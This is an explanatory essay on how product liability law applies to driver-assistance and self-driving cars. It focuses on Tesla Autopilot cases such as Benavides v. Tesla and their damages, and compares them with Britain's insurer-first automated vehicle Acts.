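# Autonomous vehicles as a test case for AI product liability

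## What a victim must prove when a car was partly driving itself

Product liability law lets people claim compensation from the maker of a product that injured them. It developed around products like ladders, solvents and machine tools, which do little until a person uses them. A car that steers and brakes on its own fits this law awkwardly because it does part of a job for which the law has always held a human responsible. Such cars are also the first widely sold autonomous systems to have killed people and brought their maker before juries, so they offer the earliest evidence of how courts may treat other AI products.

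The best-known American cases concern Tesla's Autopilot. It combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane.

### Who counts as the driver

Engineers sort automated cars on a scale from SAE International (2021), a standards body for the vehicle industry.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings and momentary help | Drives |
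| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and supervises constantly |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Drives and supervises constantly |
| 3 | Drives under limited conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions | Need not take over |
| 5 | Drives under all conditions | Need not take over |

The important line for liability is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system, such as Autopilot, assists a human driver, who must watch the road and stays responsible even while the car steers itself. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task, as defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The car is then self-driving, meaning that no human needs to control or monitor it while the system is engaged. British law draws the line in much the same place.

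The levels are engineering terms that don't bind judges, but they shape lawsuits because a crash victim's lawyer starts with whoever was driving. At Level 2 that is a person, and the victim usually claims that this person drove carelessly. If the driver's insurance does not cover a death or a lifelong injury, the victim has reason to sue the manufacturer too, but must then show that something was wrong with the car. When a self-driving system is engaged, there is no human driver, so the lawyer starts with the company behind the system.

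Another engineering term that matters in court is the operational design domain, the set of roads and conditions for which a company designed its system, such as divided highways in dry weather. A Level 2 car may or may not enforce that limit. Tesla has maintained that at Level 2 the driver decides when it is appropriate to switch the system on.

### Three ways to call a product defective

A victim who sues a driver has to prove carelessness. A claim against a manufacturer usually rests on strict liability, which requires the victim to prove that the product was defective when it left the manufacturer and that the defect caused the injury. A product can be defective even if the seller took all possible care. Details vary by state. Florida is a useful example because its law governed *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a jury divided the blame for a death between Tesla and a driver.

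A manufacturing defect is a fault in an individual unit, such as a cracked steering joint. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2020), an order approving standard jury instructions, defines it as a departure from the intended design that leaves the product less safe than it would have been if built as designed. Software fits this definition poorly because every car in the line normally runs the same code. The *Benavides* plaintiffs argued that mistakes in developing AI software might still count as manufacturing defects. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which decided which claims could go to trial, rejected this argument because no evidence suggested that this particular car differed from what Tesla had meant to build.

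A design defect is a fault in the whole product line, present even when every unit is built as designed. Florida has two tests for it, and a plaintiff may rely on either.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test covers intended use and any use the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

The federal court said that under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Under the state's looser jury instruction, jurors decide whether the design's danger outweighs its benefits. The instruction doesn't mention an alternative design, but a plaintiff would still be unwise not to present one.

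Suppose a steering aid works well on highways but poorly at junctions, and drivers can switch it on anywhere. Under the consumer expectations test, the victim's argument depends on what people believe the aid can do. If the car lets a driver use the aid on a country road, the driver may fairly assume that it works there, and a brand name or advertisement can strengthen that assumption. The manufacturer will answer that the manual restricts the aid to highways and that every licensed driver knows to watch the road. That answer has some force, but it does not defeat the claim, because switching on a feature that the car offers is a highly foreseeable form of misuse.

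The risk-utility test shifts the argument to engineering, where the obvious alternative design is geofencing, a lock that uses the car's location to keep the driving aid off outside its operational design domain. The plaintiff has to show that geofencing was feasible when the company made the car, because Florida jurors judge a design by the state of the art at that time. The easiest proof is a competitor's car. In *Benavides* the plaintiffs pointed to General Motors, whose Super Cruise system already would not run outside its domain. Jurors also weigh the lock's drawbacks, including the help that careful drivers would lose on ordinary roads. Florida law does not require the safest design possible or make a manufacturer the insurer of every foreseeable accident.

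A manufacturer can also be liable for failure to warn. Under this theory, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence made the product unreasonably dangerous. The manufacturer has no duty to warn of a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows about. A user who never read a warning generally cannot claim that its wording was inadequate, unless the manufacturer put it where people would not find it.

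A warning's content also matters. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida distinguished warnings from instructions. A dashboard message to keep your hands on the wheel is an instruction because it does not say what may happen if you ignore it. The maker of the steering aid could therefore fail in two ways, by showing a screen message that does not qualify as a warning and by burying the warning of death or serious injury in an electronic manual.

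### Several causes, one bill

Besides proving a defect, the plaintiff must show that the defect was, more likely than not, a "substantial factor" in causing the injury. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, the manufacturer wins.

A substantial factor need not be the only or main cause of an injury. Suppose a driver reaches for a phone and crashes when the steering aid carries the car through a stop sign. The driver would have avoided the crash by looking up. But without the aid, the driver might not have looked down for so long, because the car would have drifted out of its lane. The driver's inattention and the steering aid can both be legal causes of the injury. The plaintiff must still persuade a jury that this driver would have behaved differently without the aid, which is difficult because people reached for phones while driving long before steering aids were sold.

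Jurors then assign each responsible party a percentage of fault, and under the statute in the Florida Senate's *Comparative fault* (2026), each pays only its own share. If the loss is $1 million and the jury puts 60 percent on the driver and 40 percent on the manufacturer, a victim outside the car collects $400,000 from the manufacturer. The victim must collect the other $600,000 from the driver, and may not recover it if the driver has no money. The manufacturer can ask jurors to assign a share to a driver who is not a party to the lawsuit, provided it proves that driver's fault.

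The result is much harsher when the driver sues. A claimant's fault for their own harm reduces the award, and fault above 50 percent eliminates it, so the injured driver recovers nothing on the same figures.

### Blaming the driver: Hsu, Molander and Huang

The early Autopilot cases came from California, whose rules differ in detail (a driver who is mostly at fault can still recover some damages there). Tesla mainly argued that the human was responsible for the car and had failed in that responsibility, a defense that did not depend on fine points of law.

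In 2019, Justine Hsu was using Autopilot in Los Angeles when her Tesla Model S veered into the center median of a city street. By her account, the airbag broke her jaw, knocked out teeth and damaged nerves in her face. She sued for negligence, fraud and breach of contract (Nayak and Schneider, 2023, *Driver who claimed Tesla’s Autopilot caused a crash*). According to Reuters, she alleged design defects in both Autopilot and the airbag and sought more than $3 million. Tesla replied that she had used Autopilot on city streets although the manual warned against it.

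In April 2023 the jury awarded her nothing. It found that neither Autopilot nor the airbag had failed to perform safely, and that Tesla had not intentionally failed to disclose facts. *Tesla's Autopilot never claimed to be self-pilot* (Roy, Levine and Jin, 2023) reports jurors' explanations. The foreperson pointed to the audible and visual warnings that remind drivers of their responsibility, and another juror thought the accident would not have happened if Hsu had been more attentive. Her lawyer objected that the warning to put her hands on the wheel came less than a second before impact.

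Two jurors cannot speak for a whole panel, but their reasoning suggests that Tesla's warnings helped it in two ways. The warnings countered the complaint that Tesla had hidden something, and they lowered what a consumer could expect of the product. Neither juror's published remarks addressed why the car would engage Autopilot on a street where the manual ruled it out, which is the central question in a geofencing argument.

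In the Riverside case, *Molander v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs instead alleged a manufacturing defect. In 2019 Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at 65 miles per hour, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his passengers, Lindsay Molander and her eight-year-old son, were seriously injured. According to *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault* (Nayak, 2023), the passengers' lawyer argued that Autopilot had issued an excessive steering command, a fault he said a 2017 internal Tesla analysis had identified. The passengers sought $400 million. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking, that no evidence showed Autopilot was on, and that the wheel could not have turned so far so fast without help from someone in the car.

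Tesla won in October 2023, on the fourth day of deliberations. Carrier Management reported the vote as 9–3, the narrowest margin by which a twelve-person civil jury in California can reach a verdict. The court had asked the jurors only whether a manufacturing defect affected the steering, a question that Matthew Wansley, a law professor and former general counsel of a self-driving startup, said he would have found confusing as a juror. The theory was hard to win with because a manufacturing defect requires that this car departed from its design, while an internal analysis of how Autopilot might missteer sounds like evidence about the whole product line. And if Autopilot was off, its defects were irrelevant. The verdict is therefore little evidence of whether Autopilot's design encourages inattention, because nobody asked the jurors about that.

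That issue was central to the lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, in Mountain View in March 2018. Autopilot steered his Model X out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp, where it hit a barrier at about 71 miles per hour. His family claimed that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do, leading owners to think they did not need to stay vigilant.

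Federal accident investigators had already examined the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives as the probable cause that Autopilot steered into the wedge because of its limitations, and that Huang did not respond because he was distracted, probably by a phone game, and relied too much on the system. The investigators also found that Tesla's weak monitoring of driver engagement contributed to the crash, and that a damaged barrier the state had not repaired made his injuries worse. NTSB findings do not assign legal liability, but these show that one death can have several substantial factors.

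Huang had reported that Autopilot steered toward that same spot on earlier trips, and the car's data showed him correcting it, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020). His family saw this as evidence of a repeating fault, while Tesla saw it as evidence that he knew the danger and played a game anyway. Tesla settled in April 2024, the day before trial, for a sum kept secret in the court filings, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024). Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, reported that Tesla also settled, shortly before trial, a suit over a 2023 crash into a parked fire truck. A settlement may pay a family well, but it gives later plaintiffs no finding to use.

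### When the victim was outside the car

Hsu had been driving, and Molander and her son were Lee's passengers. A bystander would not have chosen the car, seen its warnings or been able to steer it.

Florida law lets a bystander sue the manufacturer. Strict liability covers all foreseeable bystanders, whether or not the manufacturer foresaw the particular one who was hurt, according to notes to the Florida Supreme Court's jury instructions. A bystander can also sue over a failure to warn someone else. The federal court in *Benavides* cited an earlier case in which a woman sued a paint manufacturer for not warning the painters at her workplace. But a bystander cannot claim negligent misrepresentation, as a buyer might, because that claim requires the plaintiff to have personally relied on the false statement, and someone hit by a stranger's car has not.

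The larger change is that blaming the driver helps the manufacturer less when the victim is a bystander. An injured driver's own fault can reduce or eliminate the award. When the victim is a bystander who was not at fault, blaming the driver only shifts part of the damages to someone else, unless the manufacturer persuades the jury that the driver was the sole cause or that the product had no defect. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* identified *Benavides* as the first of these cases with a third-party victim.

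Another case, covered in Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026), concerns a pedestrian's death in 2023 and Tesla's more advanced package, which also requires an attentive driver despite its name. In Texas, a Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old grandmother. The driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Nobody can assign the woman any share of the fault, but a claim against Tesla would have to show that a defect was still a substantial factor after the driver floored the accelerator.

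## Benavides v. Tesla: how a jury divided the blame

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a crash that killed one person and badly injured another. The jury put the rest of the blame on the driver, who had admitted he was not looking at the road.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, partly to help with a 100-mile trip to Key Largo, Florida, that he made two or three times a week. On the night of April 25, he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane road with little lighting. Autopilot was on. Its cruise control would not go above 45 mph away from highways, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard showed a notice that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator.

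Then the driver dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo survived with serious injuries.

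McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and wasn't looking. He later agreed that an attentive driver could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds at his speed.

### What Tesla could have built differently

The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate, argued that Autopilot should not have worked on Card Sound Road. Tesla told owners in the manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee switch it on there. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer and one of the plaintiffs' experts, pointed out that the car could already identify the type of road by GPS and limit its speed to match. Tesla could have used the same information to make Autopilot unavailable.

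Tesla answered that industry guidance leaves a Level 2 driver to decide where to use the system. It also said the location restrictions on rival cars belonged to hands-off systems, which need more safeguards. Judge Beth Bloom did not think the guidance settled the matter. Tesla already prevented drivers from using Autopilot's features with a door open, the seatbelt unfastened or the headlights off, so it had never left safety entirely to the driver's judgment.

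This was the plaintiffs' strongest design argument. Other carmakers had such a lock by 2019, and the NTSB had recommended one to Tesla and others after an earlier fatal crash. But a lock would not have stopped McGee from speeding or reaching for his phone.

The plaintiffs also said that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. It checked whether drivers had their hands on the wheel by measuring turning force, which is a poor guide to where they are looking. After three warnings it gave the driver a "strikeout" and switched itself off for the rest of the drive. McGee collected 23 strikeouts in three months. He would often pull over, put the car in park and shift back into drive, and on average he had Autopilot running again in two and a half minutes. On his last trip he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have given him another.

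Moore proposed a one-week suspension after each strikeout. McGee would then have driven more carefully to keep Autopilot, or lost it more often. Tesla objected that under a different rule the strikeouts would have come at different times, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that night. It also attacked Moore's "empirical study" of suspensions, which consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Bloom found the point about timing persuasive but left it for the jury to weigh. She noted that Tesla had since adopted a one-week suspension.

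Tesla had a better answer to the complaint that the car detected the obstacles and did nothing. It said its collision warning and emergency brakes were designed for a vehicle ahead in the same lane and could not reliably react to the side of a parked one. It also said McGee had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator, though the parties disagreed about which functions this switched off. The plaintiffs' experts could not name any 2019 car that would have stopped.

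To support this defense, Tesla's expert tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from the same model year. Bloom excluded his daylight tests, in which the cars approached the back of a target at 25 mph, because they were too unlike the crash. She allowed the night tests, in which the cars approached the side of a target at about 60 mph.

The plaintiffs could still win on this point without a better car for comparison, but Florida's consumer-expectations test required them to persuade jurors that an ordinary buyer would expect the Tesla to brake or sound an alarm. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had encouraged that expectation in 2016, when he said that the car would brake for any dense object, even "an alien spaceship", and that this probably worked better with Autopilot on.

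### Did drivers know the danger?

The other claim that went to trial was failure to warn. Tesla said it had no duty to warn anyone that driving without looking is dangerous. McGee had testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job.

Bloom thought Tesla had framed the issue wrongly. She saw the danger as relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she was not convinced that this danger was obvious. McGee had described Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes. A driver can accept full responsibility for the car and still overestimate how much Autopilot will help him.

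Some evidence suggested that other people made the same mistake. The federal safety regulator, NHTSA, had concluded that the name "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control. In Tesla's own survey in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself. Bloom called this a significant number, although it is a small minority and is weak evidence about drivers in Florida.

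The claim was weaker on whether a better warning would have changed what McGee did. He said Musk's statements had not affected his decision to buy the car, and he had never read the manual. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had put the manual on a touchscreen, where drivers had trouble finding the warnings. Bloom let the jury decide whether this was Tesla's fault.

### Why the case reached a jury

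Tesla had asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial, so Bloom decided only whether a reasonable jury could side with the plaintiffs, not whether Autopilot was defective.

Causation was the hardest element to prove. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other main expert, conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot. Moore conceded that McGee could have crashed anyway. Bloom answered that the plaintiffs did not need certainty, and that the long record of strikeouts made it plausible that McGee would have paid more attention if he had been steering himself.

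She did limit what the experts could tell the jury. Moore could not testify that Tesla had not trained its customers enough, or that releasing unfinished "beta" software was dangerous, because he had not explained how he reached either opinion.

The jury found for the plaintiffs. A commentary published by Marquette University Law School inferred that jurors had accepted the arguments about where Autopilot could operate and how it monitored drivers. Which argument they relied on could matter on appeal, because Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that it should get a new trial if the evidence could not support every theory put to the jury.

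### The dispute over crash data

Jurors also heard suggestions that Tesla had deleted data from the crash. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist, and in October 2025 Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not deliberately withheld the evidence.

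According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the court also called the plaintiffs "misleading" and "manipulative" for taking statements out of context.

The data matters to the appeal because it could have affected the jury's view of Tesla as a whole. Tesla's handling of the data after the crash could not have caused the crash, and punitive damages are supposed to punish the misconduct that led to the injury. Before trial, the plaintiffs argued that this handling helped justify punishment. Tesla later asked for a new trial, arguing in part that the evidence had prejudiced jurors.

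### Dividing the money

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. According to Hanson Bridgett, $59 million of this was for the pain and suffering of Benavides Leon's parents, which leaves $70 million for Angulo.

Jurors put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation is therefore:

$129 million × 0.33 = $42.57 million

The other $86.43 million was McGee's share. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought the company's total to $242.57 million.

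Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, but the two sides disagree about which figure to multiply. Tesla uses only its own share of those damages, which gives a cap of $127.71 million and a total bill of $170.28 million. The plaintiffs use the full $129 million, which gives a cap of $387 million and would leave the jury's $200 million punitive award unchanged. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, says that Bloom used the larger figure.

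Tesla has a good precedent in *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2023). The jury in that case found a tobacco company half responsible for a $300,000 loss and awarded $16 million in punitive damages, and the Florida Supreme Court compared that award with the company's $150,000 share. The Chamber adds that on the plaintiffs' reading, a company that was 1 percent responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation and could owe $3 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs can point to the statute, which refers to the compensatory damages "awarded to each claimant" and does not say whether to subtract other people's fault first.

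The cap has an exception for a company that knowingly did something unreasonably dangerous purely for financial gain. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that also supports Tesla, says the plaintiffs gave up that exception at a hearing.

The Constitution also limits punitive damages. The US Supreme Court has said that when compensation is substantial, punitive damages should perhaps be no larger. Tesla wants that one-to-one limit applied to its own share of the compensation.

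| Outcome | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Tesla's reading of the cap | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| One-to-one limit | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | $0 | $42.57 million |

Tesla also asked Bloom to cut the total compensation to no more than $69 million. That would reduce Tesla's share to $22.77 million and lower any limit based on that share.

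The plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune, and Tesla refused. Even before legal costs, only the last outcome in the table would leave Tesla better off than accepting the offer.

### When a carmaker deserves punishment

Most of the money therefore depends on whether the jury was entitled to award punitive damages against Tesla. Florida requires "clear and convincing" evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence for such damages, a higher standard of proof than for compensation. In cases against carmakers, courts ask whether the company showed a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter" in designing and marketing the vehicle.

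Bloom thought a reasonable jury could find that it had. The NTSB had warned Tesla to confine Autopilot to suitable roads, and there was evidence that Tesla could have done so but chose not to. Jurors could conclude that Tesla had put lives at risk to develop its product and increase its profits.

A Florida appeals court had reached the opposite result four months earlier. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), it refused to let a plaintiff in another Autopilot case seek punitive damages. The court found that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met all industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. It said Tesla could not be liable for leaving out technology that it had not advertised and that did not exist.

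Bloom distinguished *Banner* because it concerned whether the plaintiff could add a claim for punitive damages before a full record existed. The Washington Legal Foundation replies that the *Banner* plaintiff asked for punitive damages only after both sides had finished gathering evidence. If so, the distinction is weak. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that a federal court applying Florida law must follow the state's appeals courts unless it has good reason to think the Florida Supreme Court would disagree.

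Bloom's better reason is that she had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other manufacturers had avoided it and that Tesla could have done the same. *Banner* is a serious obstacle if the complaint is that the car failed to brake for a parked Tahoe, since nobody could identify a 2019 car that would have braked. It is less of an obstacle if the complaint is about the location lock, which did exist. The punitive award is therefore easiest to defend if it rests on Tesla's decision to let Autopilot run on roads it was not designed for.

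### The appeal and the argument about innovation

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858). The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla.

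The Washington Legal Foundation wants the appeals court to rule out punitive damages when a manufacturer followed industry standards, when it took steps to reduce the risk, or when someone else was mainly to blame. It says all three conditions applied to Tesla, which had studied driver engagement and kept refining its warnings. The third rule would matter most in driver-assistance cases, because juries will often put most of the blame on a driver who wasn't watching the road. Manufacturers would then rarely face punitive damages, however badly they had behaved.

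The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the whole verdict, arguing that it would act as an "innovation tax". The plaintiffs said the car needed a location lock and a better driver monitor only because it had Autopilot. Tesla might therefore have been safer from lawsuits if it had offered no driver assistance at all, even though such features can save lives. The Chamber also worries that jurors in 2025 may, with hindsight, treat a safety feature as standard when it was new in 2019.

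Florida law already addresses the reasonable worry about hindsight by having jurors judge a design by the technology of its time. The broader argument leaves out any new risks that come with a feature, and it makes sense to ask whether the company that added the feature controlled those risks. General Motors sold a driver-assistance system with a location lock, so the lock did not make innovation impossible. Before trial, the plaintiffs said they were asking for "a far less deadly" car, not a perfect one.

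The evidence that driver assistance saves lives does not settle this either. The Washington Legal Foundation cites a finding that such systems are associated with fewer crashes and insurance claims, but the category includes automatic emergency braking, which the plaintiffs wanted more of. They objected to a steering system that let a driver stop paying attention.

The argument is stronger against the size of the award than against liability. A company that cannot predict whether a mistake will cost $43 million or $243 million may hold back a useful product. Electrek, which is highly critical of Tesla, accepts that the argument has serious academic support but finds it strange to make on behalf of a company that a judge sanctioned for withholding crash data.

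Florida's legislature could also change the rules for future cases. Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

### Settlements since the verdict

Tesla has since settled other cases before a jury could decide them, including one about Full Self-Driving and the death of a pedestrian, Johna Story, 71. Story had stepped out of her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around a crash caused by sun glare when a Tesla hit her. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that the case had settled on undisclosed terms.

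Another was the fire-truck case, *Mendoza*, which arose from a California crash that killed the driver, Genesis Mendoza Martinez, and seriously injured his brother. In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria had allowed the family to pursue a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation. According to Lambert, Chhabria found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and held that the family could sue over Musk's claim that it was "probably better" than a human driver. He dismissed a separate claim that Tesla had concealed information.

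Chhabria was deciding only whether the claim could go forward, so he did not find that the name had misled anyone. The ruling still let the family argue that the driver himself had trusted Tesla's statements, which the *Benavides* plaintiffs could not argue because they were bystanders. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles did rule that Tesla's use of the name in its marketing was misleading, but because the decision was about advertising, it did not require proof that the name had caused a crash.

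Lambert reads the settlements as a sign that Tesla does not want juries to hear Musk's claims about Autopilot. That may be right, and the *Benavides* verdict gave Tesla a reason to avoid another trial. But Tesla had also settled the Huang case just before trial in 2024, more than a year before that verdict. The settlement terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the verdict made Tesla pay more.

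## Britain: the insurer pays first, and a licensed company answers for the driving

The *Benavides* plaintiffs waited six years for a verdict, had to prove a defect to get it, and could then collect only 33 percent of their compensation from Tesla. In Britain, under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, a self-driving car's insurer pays the victim first, without proof of fault, and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds a licensing system, in which a company answers to the government for how each authorised car drives.

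The system has had little practical effect so far. The insurance rules took effect in Great Britain on 21 April 2021, according to the legal scholar James Goudkamp. They apply only to vehicles on an official list, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), which was still empty in May 2026.

### What makes the insurer liable

Section 2 of the 2018 Act makes the insurer liable for damage from an accident that an insured automated vehicle causes while driving itself on a British road or in another public place. The victim does not have to show that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. Under section 8, the car need only have partly caused the accident, so the insurer cannot refuse to pay just because another driver also made a mistake.

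The person in the driver's seat can claim too. Traditional motor insurance covers the driver's fault, as Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* points out, so a driver who crashes alone usually has nobody to claim against. If Justine Hsu had been in a listed British car that was driving itself, she could have claimed from her own insurer and left it to pursue the manufacturer.

"Damage" means death, injury and most damage to property. It excludes the car itself, goods carried for payment, and property in the insured person's care. The law caps property claims at the limit for compulsory motor insurance but does not cap injury claims.

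Public bodies that are exempt from compulsory insurance must pay as owners. If a private owner has no insurance, the victim has nobody to claim from under section 2. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, recommended in their 2022 joint report on automated vehicles that the government arrange compensation for these victims.

### Why driver assistance is left out

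Under the 2018 Act, a car is "driving itself" only if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it, so a car using driver assistance such as Autopilot does not qualify.

The historic purpose of British motor insurance is to compensate crash victims quickly and fairly, according to the official commentary on the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. It does this by insuring drivers against their own carelessness. A self-driving car has no such driver, so without section 2 of the Act the victim might have to sue the manufacturer.

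This limit is sensible, but it leaves out some victims. Suppose a supervised car swerves too suddenly for an attentive driver to correct it. The driver was not careless, so the driver's insurer may owe nothing, and the victim would then have to prove a defect.

Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, in what Wayve calls the UK's first autonomous ride-hailing service. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars run under ordinary private hire licenses, which require a licensed driver to stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible. Section 2 does not apply to these cars, even though software may do nearly all the driving.

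The 2024 Act will make it easier to tell when a car is driving itself. Once the relevant part of Schedule 2 takes effect, a car will count as driving itself whenever an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, and each authorisation will specify how the feature switches on and off. Lawyers will then have less reason to argue about whether a human needed to be watching.

### Careless victims and skipped updates

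Under section 3, a victim's carelessness reduces the payment, as it would in a claim against a human driver. If a court finds a pedestrian 20 percent responsible for a £10 million injury, the insurer owes £8 million. To let courts divide responsibility this way, section 6 treats the car's behavior as if it were the insurer's fault. A judge must therefore weigh a person's carelessness against the conduct of a machine, which cannot be careless in the ordinary sense.

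The person in charge of the car gets nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when this was not appropriate, but a bystander can still claim.

Section 4 deals with software. A policy may exclude an insured person's own injuries if the accident was a direct result of either of these:

- software changes that the policy prohibited, made by that person or with their knowledge
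- a failure to install an update that the person knew, or should have known, was safety-critical

The insurer cannot use these exclusions against a bystander. It must pay, but can then recover the money from the insured person responsible to the extent the policy allows. An insured person who did not take out the policy is liable for altered software only if they knew the policy prohibited the change.

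### The recourse claim

Section 5 gives the insurer a recourse claim against anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer, a software supplier or another driver. The claim becomes available once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has fixed what the insurer owes. If the insurer recovers more than it paid, it must give the difference to the victim.

Under section 5, anyone else liable to the victim has "the same liability" to the insurer. An insurer that wants money from a manufacturer must therefore usually prove, as the victim would have had to, that the car was defective or that the manufacturer was negligent. British courts still have to answer the question the Florida court faced, but the victim can be paid first.

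### Which cars may drive themselves

The 2024 Act will replace the official list with a system of authorisation. To pass the self-driving test in section 1, a car must have a feature designed to let it travel safely and legally without a human controlling it or monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention", and it must be capable of doing so. The government assesses the car for particular places and conditions and writes them into the authorisation. This makes the car's operational design domain part of the legal permission, whereas Tesla could treat it as advice in a manual.

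Section 2 of the 2024 Act requires the government to write safety principles for judging these cars. The principles must aim for cars that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads that are safer than they would be without the cars.

The Law Commissions had consulted on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and something safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions left the choice to ministers.

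The Department for Transport's consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes holding automated vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent driver. It argues that this is stricter than the standard of an average driver, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A higher standard would go beyond the draft international rules and could delay cars that would save lives. Nobody has worked out how to measure a higher standard, either. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard was too low for machines that never get tired.

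The department also cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, which found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. This is good evidence that a self-driving car can be safer than ordinary drivers, but weaker evidence that another company's car will be as safe as a careful driver in Britain. The department accepts that the results may not carry over.

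### The company behind the car

Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for making sure the car keeps passing the self-driving test. Under section 6, the company must have a good reputation, enough money and the competence to do the job. The Act does not require it to be the carmaker, so a software company could take the role.

Some cars will travel with nobody able to take over. Section 12 lets the government license an operator for these journeys, and the operator must detect problems and respond to them. If a robotaxi got stuck across a junction, the operator would be the first to deal with it, but the authorised self-driving entity would be responsible for a fault in how the car interprets junctions. One company may hold both roles.

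The government regulates both kinds of company. It can order them to fix a problem, fine them, or suspend a car's authorisation while it investigates a suspected fault. A single traffic offence by the car is enough to justify action against the authorised self-driving entity. The government can also issue a redress notice, which may require a company to compensate road users. But the Act does not give crash victims a new right to sue the company, so most injury claims will still go through the insurer.

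Under section 24 a company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or withholds information that it must provide. Anyone who destroys such information to keep it from the government also commits an offence. These offences carry the strongest penalties, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years under section 25 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers who consented to the original offence can also be guilty of it.

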